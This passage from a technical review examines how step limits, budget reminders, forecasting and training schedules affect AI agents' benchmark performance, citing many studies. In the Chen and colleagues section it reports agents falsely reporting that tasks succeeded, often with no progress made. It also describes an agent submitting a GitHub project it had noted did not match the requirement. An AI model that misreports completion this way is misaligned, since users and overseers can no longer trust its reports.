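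Rescoring cannot show how the agent would have behaved if it had known about the shorter limit. Suppose S(h | m) is the success rate within h steps when the agent believes it has m steps. Rescoring runs with an announced limit of 150 gives S(10 | 150), S(20 | 150) and so on. A user who tells the agent it has 10 steps gets S(10 | 10). The cut-off model treats S(10 | 150) and S(10 | 10) as equal, but they will differ for an agent that paces itself.

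Suppose an agent has to arrange seven pieces of furniture in a room. If it expects to have plenty of time, it might spend its first ten steps inspecting the furniture and placing two pieces precisely, and it would score badly at step 10. If it were told that it had only ten steps, it could put all seven pieces roughly in place and score much better. Telling the agent about the limit could also lower its score, if the agent then rushes or gives up on a task it would have finished in time.

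The prompts in SceneActBench do not mention a step limit, so the agents were not pacing themselves towards 150 steps. The checkpoints are therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of an unannounced limit, but not of an announced one. The distinction would matter in *BABA-Bench* (2026), in which agents handle cases on behalf of patients, because its prompt gives a limit of 150 actions and shows how many remain. Scoring those runs at action 50 would measure the agents partway through plans made for 150 actions.

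Rescoring also requires output to score at each checkpoint. A Blender scene exists at every step, even if it is messy, but an agent researching a question usually has no answer until it stops. A checkpoint at step 10 therefore counts as a failure unless the researchers interrupt the run there and ask for an answer, which makes it a different experiment.

### What happens to the runs that hit the limit

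In the cut-off model so far, a run that runs out of steps counts as a failure. CLASHarness scores these runs the same way, but other systems don't, and this scoring choice can change a score as much as the limit itself.

One alternative is to grade whatever work the agent has produced when it reaches the limit. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes an agent system that carries out whole research projects. Three of its 40 runs hit a step limit, and they scored 1.0, 0.833 and 0.667 out of 1. A harness that marked every exhausted run as a failure would have given zero to the run that scored 1.0, even though that run had completed its research and was doing final checks when it hit the limit.

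When a limit cuts a run short, the scoring rule determines how much the partial work counts. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped each run of GPT-5.4-mini after 30 minutes and graded the environment as it stood. In Crafter, a survival game, the score is the share of 22 achievements that the agent has unlocked, so an interrupted run keeps credit for those it has unlocked. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, they counted anything short of a perfect score as a failure, so a run interrupted before it finished the task got no credit for its progress.

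Another option is to make the agent answer at the limit. In EpiBench, an agent that has used up its steps gets one more response to summarise its findings and answer. BABA-Bench stops all work on the case at the limit but lets the agent call its finish tool once. Some developers also train agents to answer when their steps run out.

If a share g of the forced answers is correct, the success rate becomes

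S(h) + g·U(h)

Forcing an answer at the limit can change how agents rank, even if the limit stays the same. Suppose the two invented agents have a limit of 5 and every task not yet solved is still running. If both guess correctly 20% of the time, A rises from 20% to 36% and B from 30% to 44%, so B stays ahead. But A may have spent its five steps gathering useful evidence. If 40% of its forced answers are correct, while B's rate stays at 20%, A reaches 52% and overtakes B. Users may be unable to tell a forced answer from one the agent was ready to give, unless the system labels it.

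The last option is to hand the task to another method. Yao and colleagues did this only for questions their ReAct agent left unanswered, taking a majority vote among 21 reasoning-only answers to each. The fallback added 7.7 points to ReAct's score on HotpotQA and 1.1 on FEVER, so at least 7.7% of the HotpotQA runs must have ended without an answer. If Yao and colleagues were right that more steps did not help, a higher limit would have done little for those runs. The combined score is also a poor measure of the ReAct loop, because the vote alone, without tools, scored 33.4% on HotpotQA and the combination scored 35.1%, a gain of only 1.7 points.

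## Knowing how many steps remain and deciding when to stop

An agent that does not know its step limit cannot plan for it. It may spend most of a short run exploring, or settle for a weak answer after ten steps when it had ninety left. Putting the number of remaining steps or tool calls in the agent's context is the simplest way to give it budget awareness, the ability to adapt to the budget it has left.

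Three experiments give agents information about their limit, but they change different things. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit fixed and adds a count of the remaining tool calls and advice on how to use them. *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026) gives agents that had no limit both a limit and a reminder of it. A small test with Gemma, a Google model, kept the limit fixed and added only the count.

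### A count with advice

Liu and colleagues built search agents with two tools, one for search queries and one for opening web pages. Each tool has its own budget, and the run ends when the agent gives a final answer or either budget runs out. Their Budget Tracker adds two pieces of text to an ordinary ReAct agent. After each tool result, the harness states how many units of each budget the agent has used and how many remain. The opening prompt also contains advice for each level of budget:

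| Budget left | Advice |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | Send 3–5 varied queries at once and open up to 2–3 pages |
| 30–70% | Send 2–3 more precise queries and open 1–2 pages that fill gaps |
| 10–30% | Send one focused query and open at most one page |
| Under 10% | Make one last query or page visit, only if essential |

They tested the tracker on BrowseComp, on a Chinese counterpart called BrowseComp-ZH, and on HLE-Search, a set of expert-level questions that require searching. With 100 units for each tool, these are the accuracies in per cent:

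| Model | Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ReAct | 12.6 | 31.5 | 20.5 |
| | With tracker | 14.6 | 32.9 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReAct | 9.7 | 26.5 | 14.7 |
| | With tracker | 10.7 | 28.7 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ReAct | 12.2 | 29.1 | 20.5 |
| | With tracker | 14.0 | 31.1 | 23.0 |

The tracker did better in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Each figure averages three runs, and several gains are about as large as the spread between runs, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single gain.

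A second comparison, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, shows how much of its budget the agent used:

| Agent | Budget per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| ReAct | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| ReAct | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

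When the search budget rose from 30 to 100, plain ReAct averaged less than 0.5 more searches per question. About 9% of its runs reached the limit at 30 and none did at 100, so a still higher limit could not have helped. According to Liu and colleagues, these agents stop because they think they have a good enough answer or because they are stuck. ReAct's accuracy rose 2.1 points between 30 and 100, about the same as the tracker's gain at 100, so the paper understates the rise when it describes accuracy as barely changing.

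With a budget of 10, the tracker raised accuracy by 2.5 points. The agent opened nearly twice as many pages as ReAct did with the same budget and cost about 30% more. It matched the accuracy of ReAct with a budget of 100 at about two-thirds of the cost.

These experiments always give the count and the advice together, so it isn't clear which of them helps, especially for large budgets. A run of ReAct's average length would use only 14 of its 100 searches and stay in the top row of the advice table, which tells the agent to search broadly and open several pages. That advice might improve the agent's results even without a budget.

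The gains were much larger for coding. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview a limit on its total tool calls:

| Limit on tool calls | Solved without tracker | Solved with tracker | Average calls without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 and 45.7 |
| 60 | 53.2% | not tested | 50.7 |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 and 55.1 |

At a limit of 50, the tracker added 18.6 points without increasing the number of calls. The agent without it used 46 calls on average, so many of its runs must have ended at or near the limit, and raising the limit by ten calls was enough to add 16 points to its score. The tracker probably helps because the agent submits its fix in time instead of still testing when the harness stops it, but this is a guess, since the paper does not report how the runs ended. At a limit of 70, where fewer runs were short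 of calls, the tracker added 7 points.

The pattern was similar in simulated customer service, where Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 114 retail tasks. With ten calls available, the tracker raised the agent's average success rate from 47.8% to 55.5%, even though the agent made fewer calls. With 50 available, the tracker raised the rate from 59.0% to 63.2%.

### BATS

Liu and colleagues also built a larger system around the tracker, called BATS, for Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling. It works as follows:

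1. The agent sorts the clues in the question into two kinds. Broad clues, such as a profession, are for finding candidates. Narrow details are for checking a candidate once the agent has one.
2. It writes a plan in the form of a branching checklist. It marks each item as pending, done, failed or partly done, and keeps finished items on the list so that it does not repeat them.
3. Before each round of reasoning, the harness adds the remaining budget to the context. The agent updates its plan and calls a tool.
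4. When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt has the model check it against every clue and label each clue as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
5. The model then chooses among three verdicts. If every clue is satisfied, the harness saves the answer and starts a new attempt. If a few clues remain unverified, the approach looks sound and enough budget is left, the agent continues. Otherwise it abandons the approach and starts again with a summary of what went wrong.
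6. When either tool's budget runs out, a judge model picks the best of the saved answers. If there are none, the system returns the last answer the agent proposed.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, almost twice as much as ReAct. Intermediate versions of the system show where the gain came from:

| Agent on BrowseComp, 100 units per tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.6% |
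| ReAct with Budget Tracker | 14.6% |
| BATS, stopping at the first verified answer | 18.7% |
| BATS, continuing until a budget runs out | 24.6% |

The tracker accounts for 2 of the 12 points, planning and verification for about 4, and further attempts after an answer has passed verification for nearly 6. Those attempts are expensive. The full system averaged 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, compared with 14 searches and 10 cents for ReAct.

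A fairer comparison is with a majority vote over several ReAct runs that use the same number of calls. BATS beat this method at every budget Liu and colleagues tried on a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions. On BrowseComp-ZH, the version of BATS that stops at the first verified answer passed 37% accuracy at about 23 cents per question, while voting needed more than 50 cents for a similar result. So BATS uses its calls better than simple repetition does, but most of its lead over a single ReAct run comes from checking and retrying, and only a small part from knowing the budget.

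### A limit with reminders

Gao and Peng first ran a coding agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with no step limit. For each of three models, they then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the number of steps in these runs. The limits were 44, 52 and 64 steps for Claude 4 Sonnet, and about 19, 29 and 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each tool result, the harness added a reminder of how many steps were left.

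In two further versions, the agent started with one limit and received a one-time extension to the next if it ran out. Claude, for example, started with 44 steps. If it used them all, the harness announced 8 more, for a total of 52. These are the percentages of tasks solved and the total costs for 100 tasks:

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
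| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |
| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64%, $324 | 55%, $78 | 57%, $123 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70%, $387 | 64%, $98 | 59%, $174 |

Gao and Peng recommend a limit near the 75th percentile, which cut costs by 24% to 68% and changed the solve rate by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Gemini had the largest saving. The limit reduced its steps by 28% but its input tokens by 65%, because late steps have the longest inputs. The savings would probably be smaller in practice, since the experiment did not use the discounts that providers offer for rereading unchanged text.

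Gemini also solved 65 of 100 tasks with this limit and 63 without one. Gao and Peng suggest that moderate urgency improved its work, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence for that, especially as they ran each configuration only once. They did repeat one task, which they chose because Gemini had solved it only under the limit. Gemini succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with the limit and 4 of 10 without, which is not a statistically significant difference.

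Under the tightest limit, agents mostly failed by submitting nothing. Claude submitted no patch for 16 tasks, and Gemini submitted none for 63. Claude submitted 24 wrong patches, compared with 25 when it had no limit. None of the three models submitted more wrong patches than it did without a limit, so there is little sign here that the limit made agents careless.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the reminder, because all the agents with a limit got reminders and none of the others did. Separating the effect of the reminder from that of the limit would take a third group of runs, with the same limits but no reminders. Gao and Peng approximated that group by counting every unlimited run that had lasted longer than the limit as a failure. By this estimate, Claude would have solved 24% of tasks at the 25th percentile without reminders, compared with the 60% it solved with them.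 At the 75th percentile, the gap is smaller for Claude (63% against 71%) and smaller still for GPT-4.1 (54% against 57%).

This rescoring assumes that a run still in progress at the limit had produced no patch. But a coding agent often edits the right file well before it finishes testing, so edits saved at the limit might have included a working fix. The 36-point gap for Claude therefore combines the effects of doing the work faster and declaring it finished in time to get credit.

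The change in pace itself is hard to dispute. Claude finished 27 of the 100 tasks within 44 steps without a limit, and 84 with the limit and the reminder. An agent that did not know about the limit would have had no reason to hurry.

The extensions provide a cleaner comparison than the one Gao and Peng emphasise. An agent given 44 steps and then 8 more has the same maximum as an agent given 52 from the start, so the two differ only in the information the agent has. Extensions lowered costs by 6% to 24% compared with the equivalent fixed limit, and solve rates rose or fell by no more than three percentage points.

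Gao and Peng attribute the saving to reserving extra steps for hard tasks. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because a fixed limit doesn't make an agent use steps it doesn't need. A run that finishes after 30 steps costs the same whether the limit was 44 or 52. Unless the saving is due to chance, it must come from agents finishing sooner when they believe they have fewer steps.

### A count without advice

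The Gemma test used three security exercises that require an agent to find a vulnerability in an application and retrieve hidden text. Every run had a limit of 30 steps, and in half of them the agent also received a count of the steps left. Across 505 usable runs, Gemma solved the exercise in 67.6% of runs without the count and 65.5% with it. This difference is well within chance (p = 0.64), but with about 250 runs in each group, the data would also fit a true effect of several points in either direction.

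Runs in which Gemma's reasoning mentioned the step limit almost always failed. This does not show that thinking about the limit caused the failures, because the first mention typically came at step 28 of 30, and runs that had already succeeded never got that far. At that point, Gemma sometimes repeated itself or reviewed the history of the run, and sometimes proposed a new theory that it had too few steps left to test. The limit was in its context throughout, but Gemma did not use it to change course earlier.

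The advice in Budget Tracker may matter more than the count, which would fit the Gemma result, but the experiments also differ in model, task and how tight the limit was. Two-thirds of Gemma's runs succeeded within 30 steps anyway, while the coding agents that gained most from the tracker were using nearly all their calls. Gao and Peng's reminder also gave only a count, and their agents did speed up.

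A limit on the length of a single response raises a similar issue. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* covers 250 single-response calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no tools or loop, on short tasks such as debugging a program or answering questions from documents. With a hidden cap of 250 tokens, the model wrote answers of normal length, and the cap cut off 82% of them. Only 56% met the requirements. When the prompt announced a budget of about 500 tokens, every answer was correct, and on a planning task the plan was about a third shorter relative to the code.

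This is weaker evidence for announcing limits than it seems, because the announced budget of 500 tokens was twice the hidden cap and wasn't enforced. A response could exceed it and still count as correct. The test shows that a model can't adapt to a cap it doesn't know about, which is unsurprising, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had been told about the 250-token cap.

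*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the test of token limits measured only the model's outputs, so it cannot show that any such representation caused the bad answers. Truncation is a simpler explanation for the bad answers under the hidden cap.

### Forecasting the cost of a task

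An agent needs to know how many steps remain and to estimate how much work is left, because ten steps may be plenty for one task and far too few for another. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents can make this estimate.

They first recorded complete runs with no budget constraint. They then replayed each run up to a given step and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound, or declare that it could not finish within the budget. If the true remaining cost is R and the model's range runs from L to U, a forecast for a successful run scores

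1 − (U − L)/R

when R lies inside the range, and zero when it does not. (The score also can't go below zero.) In their illustration, an agent has to name the college that the author of *The Hobbit* attended. After one search it predicts that it needs another 450 to 700 tokens, and the true figure is 570, so it scores 1 − 250/570, or 0.56. After the second search it predicts 120 to 250 and needs 180. The range is narrower, but the score falls to 0.28 because the width now matters more relative to the work that is left.

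Lin and colleagues tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, web search, software bugs from SWE-bench and the management of a simulated warehouse. The models that solved the most tasks were not always the best forecasters. These are the results on SWE-bench:

| Model | Tasks solved | Ranges that contained the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
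| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

Even GPT-5.2's forecasts were wrong more often than not. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts were too low more often than too high. Models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

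Late warnings can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that it could not be finished. Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 would have had the largest saving, but it also wrongly predicted failure at 6.6% of the checkpoints in successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so at 2.2% and would have had the smallest saving. These savings don't account for the tokens used to make the predictions.

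Teaching a model to recognise a task it can't finish seems easier than teaching it to estimate the resources a task will need. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the box-pushing puzzles, its accuracy at predicting whether it would finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, the ranges it predicted for resource use still contained the true amount only 47% of the time.

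Coding agents err in the opposite direction when they forecast clock time, overestimating how long they will take. On a mixed set of 235 tasks, Claude Fable 5 in the Claude Code harness predicted that its successful runs would take 3.1 times as long as they did, and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex predicted 9.9 times as long. Both models predict that they will work three or four times faster than a human expert, so their forecasts account for only part of their speed advantage.

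Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gave much the same estimate for every task. When asked how long they would need to rebuild various programs from scratch, they tended to answer about an hour and a half. Opus's forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs averaged 85, but they were close only because its runs happened to take about as long as its usual estimate. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes and took 17.5.

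Agents are much better at judging how long a finished run took than at forecasting how long one will take. Newer versions of these agents were right almost every time when they had access to a clock. When they had only the session history and their usual tools, they were off by only a few per cent, because the logs are full of timestamps. Their errors grew considerably when researchers removed the harness and the timestamps. A harness can easily display the elapsed time and the number of steps used, but a forecast is harder to provide because it depends on what the agent has yet to do.

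### Finishing without stopping, and stopping without finishing

An agent also has to recognise when the task is complete. Most benchmarks don't distinguish failing to do this from failing to do the task. If the task is to turn on a lamp, an agent that never turns it on and one that turns it on but keeps taking other actions until its steps run out can both score zero.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, separate these cases. Their agents carry out 1,000 short tasks in simulated houses, with limits between 5 and 40 steps. An agent sees only the view from its own position and gets no signal that an action has worked. To finish, it must submit a report on the state of the task, such as "success" or "open", and a program compares the report with the true state of the house. This produces two scores, one for reaching the goal and one for reaching it and reporting it correctly:

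| Model | Reached the goal | Reached and correctly reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but Doubao's final score was more than twice as high. InternVL ran out of steps without submitting a report in 66% of all episodes, including 201 of the 399 in which it had reached the goal. In those 201, it mostly kept moving around the house. More steps would probably not have helped much. When models reported correctly, they did so within two steps of reaching the goal on average, so an agent that had not reported by then was unlikely to report soon.

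GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem, with reports that contradicted the true state in 54% and 70% of episodes respectively. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The small gap between Claude Sonnet 4's two scores is therefore misleading. The model lost few points by failing to report because it reported nearly every time, whether or not it had done anything.

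Some of these errors might come from trouble with moving and grasping, so Chen and colleagues reran the tasks with two extra signals, one for a blocked path and one for an object out of reach. Gemini's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 points, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by 13.0. InternVL's blocked moves fell by more than a third, but its correctly reported successes rose by only 1.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and it gained less than a point overall. For these last two models, trouble with acting does not fully explain the trouble with stopping.

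Newer models still stop too early on harder physical tasks. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *Benchmarking Physical Agency*, introduce WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated robot tasks such as fetching items from six rooms in order or stacking boxes into a stable tower. Eight of the systems they tested are vision-language models, which choose the robot's movements from camera images. Each had a budget of 10 to 342 decisions, depending on the task. Their 480 episodes ended as follows:

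| How the episode ended | Goal achieved | Some credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent declared it was done | 41 | 42 | 196 |
| The budget ran out | 0 | 31 | 170 |

Agents had achieved the goal in only 15% of the cases where they declared "done". This low figure partly reflects how hard the tasks are, since the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, achieved only 13 of its 60 goals. The other declarations were not all false claims of success, because "done" in WorldLeague can also mean that the agent has given up. The reports in Chen and colleagues' test, by contrast, distinguish success from failure. Some models in WorldLeague did indicate that they had failed. After one episode, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered that no object had completed a valid trial.

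Information from the harness can affect when an agent stops. In one WorldLeague task, with full feedback on its movements, GPT-6.1 Sol placed an object and reported that it was done at decision 41. When Zhou and colleagues hid the status messages, failure reasons and recovery hints, it reached the limit of 52 decisions with the placement still unconfirmed. In another task, it stopped at decision 74 when it could read its saved notes and used all 94 decisions when it could not. Both runs got three of four placements right, so the 20 extra decisions did not improve the score. These are single runs of one model, but they suggest that some agents keep going because they lack the information to confirm that they have finished.

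## How training under step limits changes behaviour

When developers train a model inside the loop, the step limit they use influences the behaviour it learns, whereas adding a countdown to the prompt doesn't change the model itself. A model trained under one fixed, hidden limit tends to learn habits that suit that limit and keep them when the limit changes, but it can learn to adjust if developers train it under many different limits and show it each one.

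The usual method is reinforcement learning on whole trajectories. The model attempts the same task several times, and a program or another model scores each run, typically with 1 for success and 0 for failure. In one common family of methods, the advantage of run i is its score minus the average score of its group of G runs:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G

If two of eight runs succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Training then applies only to the text the model wrote, making it more likely if it came from a successful run and less likely if it came from a failed one. *TRACE* (2026), for example, excludes tool results from the training loss for its search agent, which runs until it answers or hits a limit on tool turns, context or output.

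In the basic method, every action in a run gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. The step limit determines which runs can succeed. A strategy that needs 15 steps never earns a reward under a limit of 10, so training can't reinforce it.

### Acting more or thinking more

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) first tested whether extra steps help an agent without further training. They ran Gemma 3 12B on 62 WebArena tasks with a limit of 30 steps. Most of these tasks take about six steps, so a higher limit would have made little difference, and the researchers changed the stopping rule instead. When the agent declared itself finished, the harness prompted it to look at the page again and reconsider.

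The agent changed its action about a quarter of the time. In one run, it had to change an address but stopped when it saw the right one in the address book. After the re-check prompt, it noticed that the address was only displayed and clicked the button to edit the record.

Shen and colleagues compared this with two ways of spending more computation on each step. One was to make the agent think longer before acting, and the other was to sample several actions and take a majority vote. These are the results when they applied each method once:

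| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One thought before each action | 23.81% |
| Longer thinking | 24.81% |
| Majority vote | 25.03% |
| Re-check | 26.14% |
| Re-check and longer thinking | 26.33% |
| Re-check and majority vote | 27.36% |

Success rose to at least 28% with further re-checks but levelled off at around 26% with longer thinking. Voting over more candidates used the most compute and added little. Shen and colleagues argue that another step can bring in new information, while more thinking only reorganises what the agent already has. Consistent with this, longer thinking changed only 15% of the agent's actions, mostly by reordering subtasks.

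The differences are small for a test of this size. Over three runs of 62 tasks, the 2.3-point gain from a single re-check amounts to about four of 186 attempts. The combined gain from a re-check and a vote, 3.55 points, is exactly the sum of their separate gains, although Shen and colleagues conclude that gains from different methods aren't additive. Their conclusion does hold for longer thinking.

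Re-checking starts only when the agent tries to stop, so it can correct premature stopping but can't help an agent that goes wrong earlier and never reaches an answer. Repeated re-checks also led the agent to abandon some correct answers, and success fell on the map tasks.

### Training at a fixed limit

Shen and colleagues then trained the same model on the other 750 WebArena tasks. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning that trains the model to imitate only the successful trajectories. They tried limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps in training, but always allowed 30 steps in testing.

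The agent trained with a limit of five steps learned quickly, then got worse as training continued. In testing, it often stopped too early, even though it was allowed up to 30 steps. Its training data contained no successful searches longer than five steps for it to imitate. The short limit also produced fewer and shorter successful runs to learn from, so some of the decline may be ordinary overfitting to a small dataset.

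The agent with a limit of 20 took more steps but learned slowly. Early in training, it came to favour going back and clicking random links, and it took several rounds of training to recover. The training method makes this habit likely, because if a run wanders for ten steps and then happens to succeed, the model learns to imitate the wandering along with the solution. Longer limits worked better on complex sites such as a shop's content management system, but the limit made little difference on the simpler Reddit-style forum.

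### Raising the limit during training

Shen and colleagues' solution was to start with a short limit and raise it. In round i of training, the limit is

hᵢ = clip(h_min · i, h_max)

where clip stops the value from going above h_max. With h_min = 10 and h_max = 30, the limits are 10, 20, 30, 30 and so on. The agent first learns to solve tasks directly and gets room to explore later.

A slower schedule added one step per round (10, 11, 12 and so on). On the 62 test tasks, the faster schedule scored 32.25% and the slower one 29.50%, a difference of less than two tasks. The slower schedule had only reached a limit of 19 steps when training ended after ten rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how quickly the limit rises.

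The larger experiments give stronger evidence. For WebVoyager, a benchmark of 427 tasks on 13 real websites, Shen and colleagues trained on 128,000 synthetic tasks, with a larger Gemma model judging success from the agent's actions and screenshots. They trained a separate agent for the full WebArena benchmark of 812 tasks. In both cases, they kept the limit at 20 for two rounds before raising it to 30. Every agent had 30 steps in testing:

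| Limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The agent trained and tested with a fixed limit of 30 steps scored 10.6 points lower on WebVoyager than the untrained model, so matching the two limits is not enough to ensure improvement. Training with a fixed limit of 10 worked better, even though the agent then had three times as many steps in testing.

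The agents' behaviour on held-out WebVoyager tasks helps explain the scores. With a fixed limit of 10 steps, the agent's runs kept getting shorter during training. With a fixed limit of 30, they soon became much longer, and the agent explored without a clear aim. On the rising schedule, runs shortened at first, then lengthened as the limit rose. Once the limit reached 30, the agent also returned to earlier pages and started new Bing searches more often. It wrote less reasoning per step than before training, so it used a larger share of its computation for acting.

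One WebVoyager task asks for the baking temperature of an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews. Early in training, the agent kept retrying the first recipe it found. The fully trained agent ran into a pop-up it couldn't close, tried another recipe, which gave no temperature, then returned to the list and found one that met every condition.

The same habit hurt performance on some sites. The agent trained on the rising schedule scored 45.2% on GitHub and 48.3% on Amazon, while the agent trained with a fixed limit of 10 scored 70.9% and 74.1%. The rising-schedule agent sometimes left for Bing when the site's own filters would have worked better, and when an action failed, it tended to start again from Bing instead of fixing the problem. The scores are rough because there are only about 33 tasks per site, but the case studies support the same conclusion.

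More steps did not guarantee better checking either. In another task, the agent had to find a GitHub project created in 2022. It submitted a project even though it had noted that the project was from 2021.

All of these results come from one 12-billion-parameter model, trained with a method in which it learns nothing from failed runs. A method that trains the model to make the text of failed runs less likely might work better with a fixed limit of 30 steps, because it would discourage unproductive exploration.

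### Training with a stated budget

Shen and colleagues' prompts don't mention the limit, so their agents couldn't pace themselves differently for 10 steps than for 30. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained agents to follow whatever budget the prompt states (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, 2026). They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and tested mostly on AppWorld, where an agent carries out everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps.

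The harness tells the agent its total budget at the start and the remaining budget after every step. It calculates the remaining budget as

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − κ(aₜ)

where κ(aₜ) is the cost of the action at step t. With a budget in steps, every action costs 1. With a budget in API calls (requests to the apps), the cost is the number of calls in the code, and with a budget in tokens, it is the number of tokens the model generates. A block of code with three API calls therefore costs 1 under a step budget and 3 under an API-call budget. Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kind of budget. In each group of eight runs on a task, all the runs had the same budget, drawn at random from six values. For the 9B model, the step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29.

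They measured two things. If R is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, C is the total cost of the run and b is the stated budget, then

within-budget success = P(R = 1 and C ≤ b)

compliance = P(C ≤ b)

Compliance was measured without stopping the agent at the budget, so it is the share of runs that end within the budget. A harness with a strict limit would have to cut off the rest. Within-budget success is S(b | b), the success rate at an announced limit of b steps. Neither number is enough on its own, since an agent that gives up immediately has perfect compliance and no successes.

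The untrained models often failed to complete tasks within budget, even when told the budget. With a budget of 36 steps, the 9B model succeeded within budget on 37% of tasks and the 4B model on 19%. Under token budgets, the 9B model exceeded the limit in more than half of its runs. The prompts included a count of the relevant resource and advice on saving it, much like Budget Tracker, which improved the results of larger models without training.

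Reinforcement learning that rewarded only solving the task raised success but left compliance with the budget weak. The agent used about the same number of steps, tokens or API calls whatever its budget. Training with a penalty for exceeding the budget generally improved both success and compliance. Agents trained this way used more steps or tokens when the budget was larger and when the task was harder, but under API-call budgets, the number of calls depended mainly on the task's difficulty.

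The agents also improved with budgets not used in training, on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks that they had not trained on. Lamb and colleagues had the agents write code the same way in ASTRA as in AppWorld, so the transfer test changed the tasks and tools but not the form of the actions.

### Packing more into each step

An agent with few steps can do more in each one. Lamb and colleagues counted the 9B model's API calls per step in runs that stayed within a step budget. Agents trained with three of the budget-based rewards made around 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. In one training run, an agent with two steps left put several delete operations into one block of code.

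The prompt tells every agent to batch calls that don't depend on each other's results, so these agents did not come up with batching themselves. With a budget of 15 steps, the untrained model averaged 1.45 calls per step, and training for task success alone lowered that to 1.03. Small steps may be safer when extra steps carry no penalty, because the agent sees the result of each call before making the next. The other prompt instructions also ask for small chunks of code.

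Some of the extra batching at a budget of 10 steps may come from how Lamb and colleagues selected runs. Their figures exclude runs that went over budget, and an agent can complete a task that needs 18 calls in 10 steps only by batching some of them. The remaining runs would therefore show more batching at a tight budget even if the agent ignored the budget.

Batching also reduces the number of times the agent can react. In BabyAI, a grid world that Lamb and colleagues used as a second environment, an agent can send several moves in one turn, but it sees nothing until they have all run, and one unrecognised move cancels the whole block and still uses up the turn. Batching works when the agent already knows the way. With a budget of seven turns, one agent planned its route, sent the seven moves to reach the second of two doors in one turn, and finished in four turns.

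Batching lowers the number of steps but not the number of API calls, so a step limit is the wrong limit to train under if the goal is to limit requests to a paid service.

### Letting training runs overspend

Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that take the budget into account. Four of them show what happens to runs that go over:

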